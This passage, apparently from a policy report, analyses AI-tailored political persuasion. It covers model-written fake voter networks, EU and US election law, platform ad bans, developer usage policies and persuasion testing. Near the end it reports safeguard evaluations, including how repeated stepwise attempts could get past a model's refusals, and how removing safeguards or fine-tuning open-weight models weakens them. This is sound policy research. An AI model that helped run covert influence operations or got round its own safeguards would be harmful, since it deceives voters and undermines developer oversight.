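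Cheap AI conversations could also make it more expensive to reach people, because if every campaign sends more texts, fewer people may answer each one. A woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she sometimes gets five political texts a day and finds them "super, super annoying". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it.

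Campaigns also seem to worry about being found out. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said clients don't like to go public, partly because it is unclear how voters will react. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressives, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because people can provoke a chatbot into saying something horrible in the candidate's voice.

### Posing as a member of the group

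Covert campaigns have used language models to write as ordinary voters. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 social media accounts that posed as American conservatives and used language models to write replies to real people's posts. The network opposed some Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections, and its targets included the 2024 presidential race.

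The accounts made more than 130,000 posts between March and September 2024, or about 190 each. Hiring people to write that many would have been expensive. Exposure cost almost nothing, because the replies appeared under posts that already had readers. This is close to the free-exposure case above, where cheap writing makes the most difference.

It is still unclear whether better steering would help such a network much. Any chatbot can write a short conservative reply from a one-line persona prompt, and a reader is unlikely to notice a poor imitation in two sentences. Steering toward a real sample of opinions might matter more for longer arguments, or for a group that models have less information about than American conservatives.

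The number of posts doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. When GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's own party, its messages were no more persuasive on average than messages in no particular voice. A crowd of fake supporters might work by making an opinion look popular, but a test of a single message can't measure that.

The network's operators also risked discovery. Linvill and Warren exposed the network about six months after it began, while it was still active. If discovered, an anonymous operator may lose only some accounts, whereas a candidate could lose an election. Covert operators therefore have less to fear from the penalties that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured, as long as nobody identifies them.

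### Shaping what popular chatbots say

A campaign could avoid most of the cost of exposure by influencing the chatbots that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. When someone asks a chatbot about a candidate, the campaign doesn't need an advertisement or text message to start the conversation.

Parties have begun to study how chatbots present their messages. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots' answers to repeated questions about the parties' economic messages. The chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican message, which was about producing more energy and cutting the cost of government. Their account of the Democrats' arguments was "fragmented". The chatbots mostly cited news coverage, although the strongest references were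 explainers from news outlets and partisan sources.

The study suggests that a model is more likely to describe a party's position coherently if the party's campaign material, official records and press coverage are consistent. This is an argument against tailoring messages, because if a party gives bakers, musicians and farmers different reasons to support it, a chatbot may combine them into a confused account of its position.

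People may also do the tailoring themselves by telling the chatbot who they are. In 2024, the Utah consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT which candidate he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". KSL reported that ChatGPT recommended a candidate because of a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate did not have. A campaign that got a false claim of an endorsement into a chatbot's sources could benefit from such a mistake without knowing anything about the voter.

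Chen and colleagues warned in 2026 that someone who gained control of a widely used AI system could persuade people on a large scale and target particular groups. They would not need to buy advertising, and might also have a long record of what each user had said. Steering would then cost little per person reached. But a company that did this would have to hide it from its users and staff.

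## What does election law restrict?

Election law restricts how campaigns use personal data, who can pay for their advertisements and what campaigns must disclose. It rarely stops a campaign from writing a message to suit a group. The European Union has gone furthest, by requiring a person's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to choose which online political advertisements they see. The United States has no equivalent rule, and the First Amendment would make one hard to defend in court.

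| What the rule acts on | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Explicit consent for targeting online; no profiling with sensitive data | No general federal rule for campaigns |
| Delivery | The same consent rule covers algorithms that pick an advertisement's audience | Consent for calls to mobile phones that use an artificial voice |
| Content | Mostly left to each country | State laws on deceptive synthetic media, some of which courts have struck down |
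| Disclosure | A label with the sponsor, cost and any targeting | A notice of who paid, on paid advertisements |
| The AI system | A ban on some manipulation, and stricter duties from December 2027 for systems meant to influence votes | No federal equivalent |

Rules on personal data have little effect on steering. Someone can use published poll results to steer a model toward bakers' preferences, and a finding that 60% of bakers get up before seven doesn't identify any baker. The rules start to matter when a campaign tries to send its message only to bakers.

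### What counts as political advertising?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers any message from or for a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a campaign organization, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers a message from anyone else if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, people's votes or a piece of legislation. If a town held a referendum on the 4 a.m. bus, an advertisement from the bakers' association would count, even if no party was involved.

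The message also has to be one that people normally pay for, that an organization produces in-house, or that belongs to an advertising campaign. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity don't count, and neither do newspaper editorials, unless a third party pays for them.

According to the regulation's preamble, only the targeting rules apply to in-house work. So a party that writes its own posts and publishes them for free doesn't have to label them, but it still needs consent if it uses personal data to decide who sees them online.

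Advertisers have found the definition hard to use. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, held a meeting with 232 participants. Its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records many complaints that the definition was unclear and says that some companies had given up political advertising completely as a result.

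### Rules on personal data and delivery

Under Regulation 2024/900, anyone who uses personal data to target an online political advertisement has to meet three conditions:

1. They collected the data from the person it describes, so they can't buy it from a data broker.
2. That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling with sensitive data, which includes data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership.

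Consent can't override the third condition. A website could show the bus advertisement only to bakers if they had told the site their job and agreed to this use of it, but it couldn't show an advertisement only to Catholics, even if they had all agreed. It also couldn't guess who was Catholic from the pages they visited, because the ban covers sensitive traits inferred from ordinary data, even if the inference is wrong.

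Researchers have steered models toward many groups defined by sensitive traits, such as Hindus and Republicans, and toward others that aren't, such as women and people over 65. A campaign in Europe can therefore steer a model toward almost any group but can target only some of those groups online.

The preamble also suggests that companies could limit targeting to combinations of five categories of data. This limit would probably do little to reduce persuasion, because in the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, tailoring to one trait worked as well as tailoring to four.

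The same three conditions apply to "ad-delivery techniques", in which an algorithm uses personal data to increase an advertisement's reach. If a campaign asks a platform to show its advertisement to everyone in town, but the platform's algorithm starts showing it mainly to bakers because they click on it, the platform needs the bakers' consent.

The regulation exempts newsletters that parties and nonprofits send to their members and subscribers, unless the sender uses personal data to select who gets which message. This condition is one of the few places where the regulation comes close to restricting tailoring.

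Older European laws overlap with these rules. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing any advertisement based on profiling with sensitive data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirms that this ban applies even if the platform has a valid reason to process the data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

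Enforcing the GDPR against political parties has been slow. In the 2021 German election, parties used Facebook to target people by their political interests, and the privacy group noyb filed complaints against six of them in March 2023. Rijo (2026) reports in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* that Berlin's regulator decided four of the cases in September 2026, five years after the advertisements ran and after Germany had held another federal election. The regulator found that all four parties had broken the law but didn't fine them.

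The United States has no federal law like this. Most state privacy laws apply to businesses but not campaigns, and campaigns can get voter files that list people's names, addresses and often their party.

American law is stricter about phone calls. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a caller needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, even for political calls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled the next month that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and it later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. But the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act.

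Text messages are less restricted. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for texts sent with an "autodialer", but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts a list of registered voters usually doesn't need such a generator.

### Rules on disclosure

Every paid political advertisement in the EU must have a label showing the sponsor's name, the election it concerns and whether the ad was targeted. The label must link to a notice with more details, including how much the sponsor spent, where the money came from and whether an earlier version of the ad was taken down for breaking the rules.

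If the advertiser used personal data for targeting online, people must also be able to find out which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. There is no similar requirement to reveal that an AI system wrote the advertisement. A reader could learn that an advertisement was aimed at women over 65 without learning that a model steered toward their preferences wrote it.

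In the last three months before an election, companies can sell political advertising services only to EU citizens, foreign permanent residents who can vote in that election, and organizations based in the EU that foreigners don't ultimately control. Buyers declare which category they fit. Sellers have to demand a correction only if the declaration is obviously wrong, so the rule is much less effective against foreign sponsors who lie.

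Breaking the transparency rules can cost a sponsor or advertising company up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Data protection regulators enforce the targeting rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most violations count as particularly serious in the last month before an election, when publishers must also process most complaints within 48 hours.

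The EU is also building a public database of online political advertisements. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* says a pilot version opened on October 12, 2026. A complete database would let journalists compare what a party told bakers with what it told musicians, but only for paid advertisements declared as political.

In the United States, paid online advertisements that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate must carry a notice of who paid for them, but unpaid posts don't need one. The law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections at any time. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces these rules. In spring 2025 it lost the quorum it needs to open cases, and it still lacked one at the end of that year.

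### Google and Meta stop selling political advertisements

Google and Meta left the European market for political advertising instead of adapting to the new regulation. Google stopped on September 22, 2025, and Meta on October 6 (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026, *The Enforcement Gap*). TikTok had banned political advertisements worldwide in 2019.

In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" for its decision and objected above all to the limits on targeting and delivery. It said it could either build an advertising product that worked for nobody, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop offering these ads in the EU. Politicians can still post on its platforms for free.

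Meta has a commercial interest in personalized advertising, but smaller companies made similar complaints at the EDPB's meeting. They said that building a separate consent system for political advertising would be prohibitively expensive and that no ready-made one was widely available. Some also doubted whether it is legal to use an IP address, which gives a rough location, to show an advertisement only in the town holding the election.

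Sifaoui (2025) argues in *Political Advertising After the TTPA* that the problem is more fundamental than cost. The regulation requires an explanation afterward of why a particular person saw an advertisement, but advertising platforms evolved to predict who will respond to one. Sifaoui also found that several other platforms had quietly changed their rules on political advertising, sometimes outside the EU as well.

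### What happened to the advertisements?

Most political advertisements disappeared. *The Houdini Ads* (2025), by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, describes this as a clear result of the bans, although some advertisements still appeared on both Google and Meta.

In Hungary's April 2026 election, a determined advertiser could easily get around the bans. Voltsichina and colleagues studied four anonymous Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated videos at a single constituency of about 76,000 voters. Together, the pages ran 662 advertisements. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 advertisements for just five videos. When one advertisement ended, another with the same video appeared by the next day in 96% of cases. At one point, 17 copies of one video were running.

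Meta usually acted on reported advertisements within a day, but it doesn't seem to have connected new copies with the ones it had already removed. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements that researchers reported to it, even though their content was nearly the same as that of some advertisements Meta had taken down.

The campaign doesn't seem to have worked. Kutyakalandok promoted a small party and criticized the main opposition party, Tisza, probably to split the opposition vote, but Tisza's candidate won the constituency anyway. All four pages also chose their audience by location. The campaign shows that the bans can be evaded, but it isn't evidence that tailoring to groups is effective.

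Advertisements from ordinary politicians have also appeared despite the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians' advertisements still running in September 2026. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban* concludes that the bans have made paid political advertisements harder to find but have not eliminated them. An advertisement that nobody declares as political has no label showing who paid for it, so the bans have partly defeated the purpose of the regulation.

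It is less clear who has gained politically. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the withdrawal hurt Germany's mainstream parties most. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements. The far-right AfD spent only 2.75% of this, while the Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD. The group thinks the loss of these advertisements probably contributed to the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026.

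That claim goes further than the evidence. Hundreds of advertisements per person barely changed turnout in the American campaign that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, so losing a few probably didn't change a German state election much. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, found that parties with a larger share of the advertising also tend to get a larger share of the vote, but thinks this is mainly because big parties have more money.

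The effect of the bans also depends on who was buying advertisements before. In Hungary, the government and its allies paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025, according to Political Capital. The bans therefore took an advantage away from the party in power.

### Rules on content

Regulation 2024/900 leaves the content of advertisements to other laws. A party can tell bakers that a new bus will save them money and tell musicians that it will get them home safely, as long as it labels both advertisements and follows the rules on data.

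American lawmakers have paid more attention to content, particularly to synthetic media such as fake videos of candidates. By the end of 2025, more than half the states had laws on its use in elections. Some ban deceptive fakes for a set period before an election, while others only require a label.

Courts have been skeptical of the broader laws. California banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content within 120 days of an election. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement that imitated her voice. In August 2025, a federal judge struck the law down under the First Amendment. A second California law would have required large platforms to remove or label such content. The judge struck it down too, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

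In 2024, the Federal Election Commission confirmed that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. It declined to write new rules on AI.

These laws do little to restrict a steered message. A leaflet written in language that bakers find natural contains no fake video, impersonates no candidate, and may make only true statements.

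### Could American law restrict tailoring?

A law against tailoring political messages would probably fail in court. The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and courts normally uphold a restriction based on content only if the government shows that the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

A consent rule like the EU's would have a better chance, but the Supreme Court has already rejected something similar. Vermont had barred drug companies from using a doctor's prescribing records for marketing without the doctor's consent. Salespeople used these records to tailor their pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down the law 6–3, partly because it singled out one kind of speaker with one kind of message while letting researchers and others use the same records. A privacy law that restricted everyone's use of political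 data might fare better than one aimed at campaigns.

Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement to say who had paid for an advertisement. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected the right of a woman who opposed a school tax to hand out anonymous leaflets.

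### Rules on the AI system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, and its ban on manipulative systems can matter for elections. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

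A steered model that makes ordinary arguments almost certainly isn't covered. A chatbot that lies about who it is might be, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The act's preamble mainly refers to damage to people's health or finances, and it is unclear whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

The act also lists "high-risk" systems, whose makers have to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, such as a chatbot that argues with voters. It leaves out systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organizing a campaign's logistics, including programs that plan canvassers' routes.

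These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). France's presidential election in spring 2027 will therefore take place before the duties apply.

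Steering could also change who is responsible for a system under the act. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't intend it to influence votes, so the chatbot isn't high-risk when it goes on sale. But someone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's duties. A campaign that fine-tuned an open-weight model to persuade voters could therefore take on those duties, including the paperwork.

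A separate rule requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions said that the rule would apply from August 2, 2026, and that the planned amendments would not postpone it.

The United States has no similar federal law, and some politicians have tried to stop the states from passing their own. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so each law stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

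### A steered advertisement that everyone sees

Suppose a campaign uses a model steered toward bakers to write an advertisement for the bus, then pays a local news site to show it to every visitor. In the EU, the advertisement needs a label and a transparency notice. The campaign doesn't need anyone's consent, because it isn't using personal data to choose who sees the advertisement.

The three conditions do apply if the campaign buys the advertisement through a platform that uses personal data to find the people most likely to click. This is a delivery technique, so the conditions apply even though the campaign did not ask the platform to target bakers.

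The law is less clear if the campaign puts the advertisement on a website about bread. Most readers might be bakers, but the site hasn't processed any data about them. People at the EDPB's meeting disagreed about how the rules should treat this kind of contextual advertising.

It is also uncertain whether the model would be high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027. Voters read what it wrote, which suggests they are exposed to its output. But if a member of staff rewrote the draft first, the campaign could argue that voters aren't *directly* exposed. The argument would be stronger if the campaign used the model only to simulate bakers and wrote the advertisement itself.

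In the United States, the advertisement might need a notice of who paid for it. If it concerns a local vote, this depends on state law. Federal election law doesn't restrict using a steered model to write it.

### Unpaid posts from fake members of a group

Suppose someone sets up 100 social media accounts that pose as bakers and has a steered model write posts about the bus. Election law probably handles this case worst, although it is also where steering could save the most money.

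In the EU, much depends on who runs the accounts:

- If a contractor runs them for pay, they are probably a political advertising service, and the posts need labels.
- If the campaign's own staff run them, the posts are in-house work. They don't need labels, and the rules on targeting don't apply if anyone can see the posts.
- If a volunteer runs them, the volunteer could claim to be expressing a personal opinion, which is exempt.

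The volunteer's claim is weaker if they post on a campaign's behalf or are generally active in politics, since the preamble lists both as relevant. But the regulation doesn't address invented people, so it is unclear whether posts written as 100 imaginary bakers can count as one real person's opinion.

In practice, platforms do much of the enforcement. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections, but doesn't specify how they should deal with a particular network of accounts. During the Hungarian campaign, researchers reported 105 TikTok accounts that seemed to be working together. TikTok replied that it had found no violations and gave no explanation, so Voltsichina and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had investigated properly. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, thinks covert influencers and fake amplification were a bigger risk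 on TikTok than disguised advertisements, but warns that outsiders can see very little of what happens there.

The AI Act requires people to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. An AI-generated post in which a made-up baker complains about the night bus may not count as informing the public.

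American federal law doesn't require a notice on unpaid posts, and anonymous political speech has constitutional protection. California bans using bots to deceive people about the bot's artificial identity in order to influence a vote. That law would cover automated accounts but not a person who copies and pastes a model's text. Foreigners who pay for the accounts break the federal ban on foreign spending, but prosecutors can rarely reach them.

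British law covers more unpaid material. Since November 2023, it has required parties, candidates and registered campaigners to put their name and address on much of their unpaid online election material too. This helps when a party forgets to identify itself, but someone posing as 100 invented bakers is unlikely to add a truthful address.

### A campaign chatbot that adapts as it talks

Finally, suppose a campaign's website has a chatbot that argues for the bus. A visitor tells it that she is a baker and a Catholic, and the chatbot mentions that the bus would also get her to early Mass.

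This is illegal on a strict reading of Regulation 2024/900. The chatbot has used one person's personal data, including her religion, to address a political message to her. Even her explicit consent wouldn't make using her religion this way lawful.

On a looser reading, targeting means choosing who sees a message, and this visitor chose to start the conversation. The chatbot only answered what she said, as a human canvasser would. The definition of targeting partly supports this reading, because it covers addressing an advertisement "only to a specific person or group", not changing what the advertisement says. But each of the chatbot's replies goes to only one person.

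Regulators haven't settled how to distinguish permissible personalization from prohibited profiling. Before its March meeting, the EDPB (2026) asked companies how they do it, and the companies said the difference wasn't clear in practice. The EDPB was still at an early stage of drafting its guidelines. A cautious campaign could make its chatbot ignore sensitive facts, but this would be difficult because almost anything people say to a political chatbot reveals a political opinion.

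The labeling rules cover a chatbot's private messages only if a political advertising service is involved, so a campaign that hired a texting company would probably need labels, while one that ran its own chatbot probably wouldn't. In both cases, the chatbot has to make clear that it is an AI. It is also the most obvious example of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because voters read its output unedited.

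In the United States, the law depends more on how a campaign's chatbot contacts voters than on what information it uses about them. The campaign needs consent for the chatbot to make voice calls to mobile phones. It usually doesn't need consent for the chatbot to text a list of voters, especially if a person sends the first message. California's law on bots applies to websites and apps, and it isn't clear whether it extends to texts. No federal rule prevents the chatbot from using someone's religion to choose an argument.

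### Should the law restrict more?

Critics of regulation argue that tailoring a message is an ordinary part of political speech, as when a candidate talks to farmers about milk prices and to students about rents. Few people would want a regulator to decide when that becomes manipulation. Rules on targeting can also make it harder to reach people at all. Contributors at the EDPB's meeting worried most about local elections and referendums, where a small campaign has little use for an advertisement that the whole country sees.

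These critics can also point to the evidence on persuasion. If personal information makes a chatbot about half a percentage point more persuasive, preventing that is a weak reason to restrict political speech, and an American court would want a much stronger one.

Supporters of regulation have reasons that apply even if tailored messages don't persuade people. People may not want a party to know their religion or guess their politics. The preamble to Regulation 2024/900 also warns that targeting fragments public debate. A party that makes incompatible promises to two groups can avoid criticism if neither group sees what the other was told.

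Concern for privacy supports requiring consent before a campaign uses personal data. The worry that a campaign will make incompatible promises to different voters supports keeping a public record of every version of an advertisement, which would be useful even if nobody had used personal data. Neither concern is a good reason to stop a campaign from using a steered model to write a leaflet that anyone can read.

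Who Targets Me argues that the EU should have required only transparency and identity checks for advertisers, and that the platforms would then probably have stayed. This is plausible because Meta already labeled political advertisements and kept a public library of them, and it objected mainly to the limits on targeting. But without those limits, the only restriction on parties using people's data without asking would have been a privacy law that took five years to produce a reprimand.

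The Commission may try to keep both parts and make them easier to follow. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting with stakeholders on November 4 about making the law clearer and cheaper to comply with. Clearer rules on location and consent might bring some advertisers back, but they wouldn't affect the fake bakers, who didn't buy any advertisements.

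## Which safeguards would help?

The best-tested safeguard is a short warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade you. In two experiments from September 2026, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by a quarter to a half, depending on how the results are averaged. AI companies' rules for their own models probably make covert campaigns harder to run, but they don't affect people who use open-weight models. There are reasonable arguments for most other proposals, but very little evidence.

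Readers can judge each proposal by which step of a campaign it affects, whether anyone has shown that it works, how a campaign could get around it, and what legitimate uses it would prevent. For example, a rule that only makes writing messages harder does little against a campaign that spends nearly all its money on reaching people.

### What developers allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit anyone from using the company's products to create campaign messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. The rules apply to messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They cover messages written for particular groups, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

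Campaigns can still use ChatGPT to summarize polls for their staff, brainstorm slogans and draft a speech that a person will give. If a town were voting on a 4 a.m. bus, a campaign could ask for a summary of what bakers think and a speech to give in a bakery, but not for one leaflet for bakers and another for musicians. So the rules restrict writing and outreach but mostly allow campaigns to find out what a group thinks, which is the step where steering helps most.

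The November 12, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts deception instead. It bans fake personas, hidden sponsors, false information about candidates or voting, and mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Anthropic would allow both leaflets but not the 100 fake bakers. A texting service like Convos could use Claude if its chatbot identified itself as a chatbot, but OpenAI's rules would prohibit using its models this way even with that disclosure.

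Both companies also have rules about influencing voters through chatbots those voters already use. Anthropic bans using Claude to build networks of supposedly independent websites that feed misleading content to search engines and AI systems. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that the company doesn't run political advertisements in ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred people from promoting any candidate, party or issue. Users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, so in 2025 Anthropic switched to narrower bans on deception and voter targeting. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the newest version of the policy no longer includes one of these, the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

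Google and Meta have also concentrated on deception. Google's policy for its generative AI products, revised in December 2024, banned deceptive claims about democratic processes. Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama 3 models banned disinformation and fake engagement. Neither company banned campaigning or tailored messages as such.

Since tailoring seems to add so little persuasion, banning it would prevent little harm. A ban would also deprive a candidate with two staff members of cheap help that a richer rival can buy from consultants. On this evidence, rules against deception seem better targeted. But OpenAI's approach may be easier to enforce, because a developer can see that someone has asked for 500 versions of a campaign text but usually can't tell whether the account that will post them belongs to a real baker.

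### Do developers enforce their rules?

Models rarely refuse to persuade. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to argue for their assigned side in 100% of conversations. This wasn't necessarily a failure of the companies' policies, because the chatbots argued about tuition and the minimum wage, and OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers candidates, parties and ballot measures but not every political issue. Still, companies can't count on refusals to stop a campaign, so they have to monitor how people use their models.

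Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several tests of its models, including one with 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. A high score shows that a model can distinguish misinformation from ordinary campaigning, but not that it would refuse to tailor a message.

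The models did less well in simulated conversations where someone tried to set up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Even the higher rate wouldn't do much to stop someone who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would get past Opus 4.7 about 46% of the time. Anthropic also monitors models in use, which might catch someone who keeps trying.

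Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. This suggests that the safeguards help, but it also raises concern about open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

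It is harder to tell how much misuse gets through in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations if that is a simple share of the sample. The analysis covered Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. A firm that wanted to text a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the model, and its conversations wouldn't appear in that count.

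A low rate can still hide a serious problem, because a few operators can run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, devotes about 40 pages to influence operations. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fake news sites.

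These cases show that companies catch some covert operators. They also suggest that open-weight models aren't yet a perfect substitute, since the operators could have used them to reduce the risk of getting caught. But a list of operations that a company disrupted can't show how many it missed, and nearly all of this evidence comes from the company itself. Regular tests by outsiders would be more convincing.

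Stricter enforcement has a drawback too. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act when it learned that a customer had broken its rules, and now acts when it suspects a violation. It may respond with a warning. The change should help against a network that switches accounts every week, but it also makes an honest campaign more likely to lose access in the last days before an election, when an appeal may come too late.

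### Why these rules don't reach open-weight models

A developer can enforce a usage policy when it runs the model itself, because it can read or scan requests, notice that twenty accounts are producing posts for the same fake personas, and close those accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests and has no account to close.

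Some open-weight models have licenses that forbid deception, and a developer could in theory sue someone who breaks the terms. But the developer would first have to find out which model wrote an anonymous post. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In January 2024, OpenAI cut off Delphi, a startup that had made a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates, had wanted the chatbot to support his campaign. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

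Developer rules may work best against people who want the strongest model or lack the skills to run their own. They are least effective against a patient, well-funded operator, who might not lose much by switching to an open-weight model, because persuasion training can make even a small one about as persuasive as some much larger models.

### Should researchers hold back steering tools?

Researchers could release steering tools in stages, first to people who explain how they plan to use them and later to everyone. This safeguard would apply at the learning step, before a campaign has written anything.

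Withholding most existing tools probably wouldn't delay anyone for long. The adapters in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* came from Pew polls already available to researchers, and the model that wrote the training replies, GPT-OSS-120B, is open-weight. A campaign that couldn't download the Republican adapter could train one in a few hours with the same polls and model.

Withholding makes more sense for data that a campaign couldn't easily collect. Surveys of small groups are one example, particularly if the group is vulnerable or the answers could identify people. Records of persuasive conversations are another, since collecting tens of thousands of them is expensive. Releasing reward models trained on such records seems to call for more caution than releasing adapters that imitate women or Republicans.

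Some of the harm from requiring applications for adapters would fall on the people steering was meant to help. A charity that wants a chatbot to serve widowed people better might have no machine-learning staff, so it would depend on a ready-made adapter more than a national party would. An application form might deter the charity without stopping the party.

### Testing persuasion before release

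Releasing the tool along with better tests would be a safer default. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* argues that researchers should report gains and side effects separately for each group instead of a single score for fit. It found that steering changed different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions, so an average could make large changes look small. It also found that the gap between the groups a model matched best and worst was wider after training, which a single average would also hide.

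The same report could include tests of persuasion and factual accuracy. Researchers would have a steered and an unsteered model write about the same issue, then show members of the group one of the two messages at random. They would measure how much each message changed readers' views and check whether its claims were true.

Checking claims is easier than measuring persuasion, because a model with web access can do most of the checking without recruiting anyone. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a persuasion experiment needs about 1,100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain from steering. Testing two versions on 13 groups would take about 28,000 people and cost about $68,000, at the $2.39 per Prolific conversation used in the earlier cost comparison. A large company could easily pay this, but many university researchers couldn't. An experiment of this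 size would still be unlikely to detect a gain of half a point.

Ranking models by persuasiveness is difficult even with very large experiments. In the August 2025 experiment, which had 12,988 participants, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8, a gap roughly as large as its margin of error. Chen and colleagues found a similar order on the other issue, with Claude first, and suggest using their method to compare the risks of different companies' models. Using the same test for every company would still prevent each one from choosing the test that makes its models look safest.

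Testing doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Someone who steers a model in private won't run the test, and a campaign could use published results to learn which groups a steered model persuades best. Researchers could reduce that second risk by publishing only whether any group's gain passed a set limit and sharing the details only with people who study safeguards. The main benefit of testing is that people would no longer have to guess how much steering adds to persuasion. If it turned out to add 5 points for some group, the case for restricting it would be much stronger.

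### Archives that show every version

Platforms could publish every version of a political advertisement, with its dates, its cost, the audience the sponsor chose and the audience that saw it. This safeguard addresses which messages people see, and it mainly targets contradictory promises to different audiences rather than persuasion.

Sifaoui writes that a decade of platforms' voluntary transparency programs did not produce a consistent minimum of visibility. European law now requires much more transparency, but Sifaoui expects some advertisers to move to channels that get less scrutiny.

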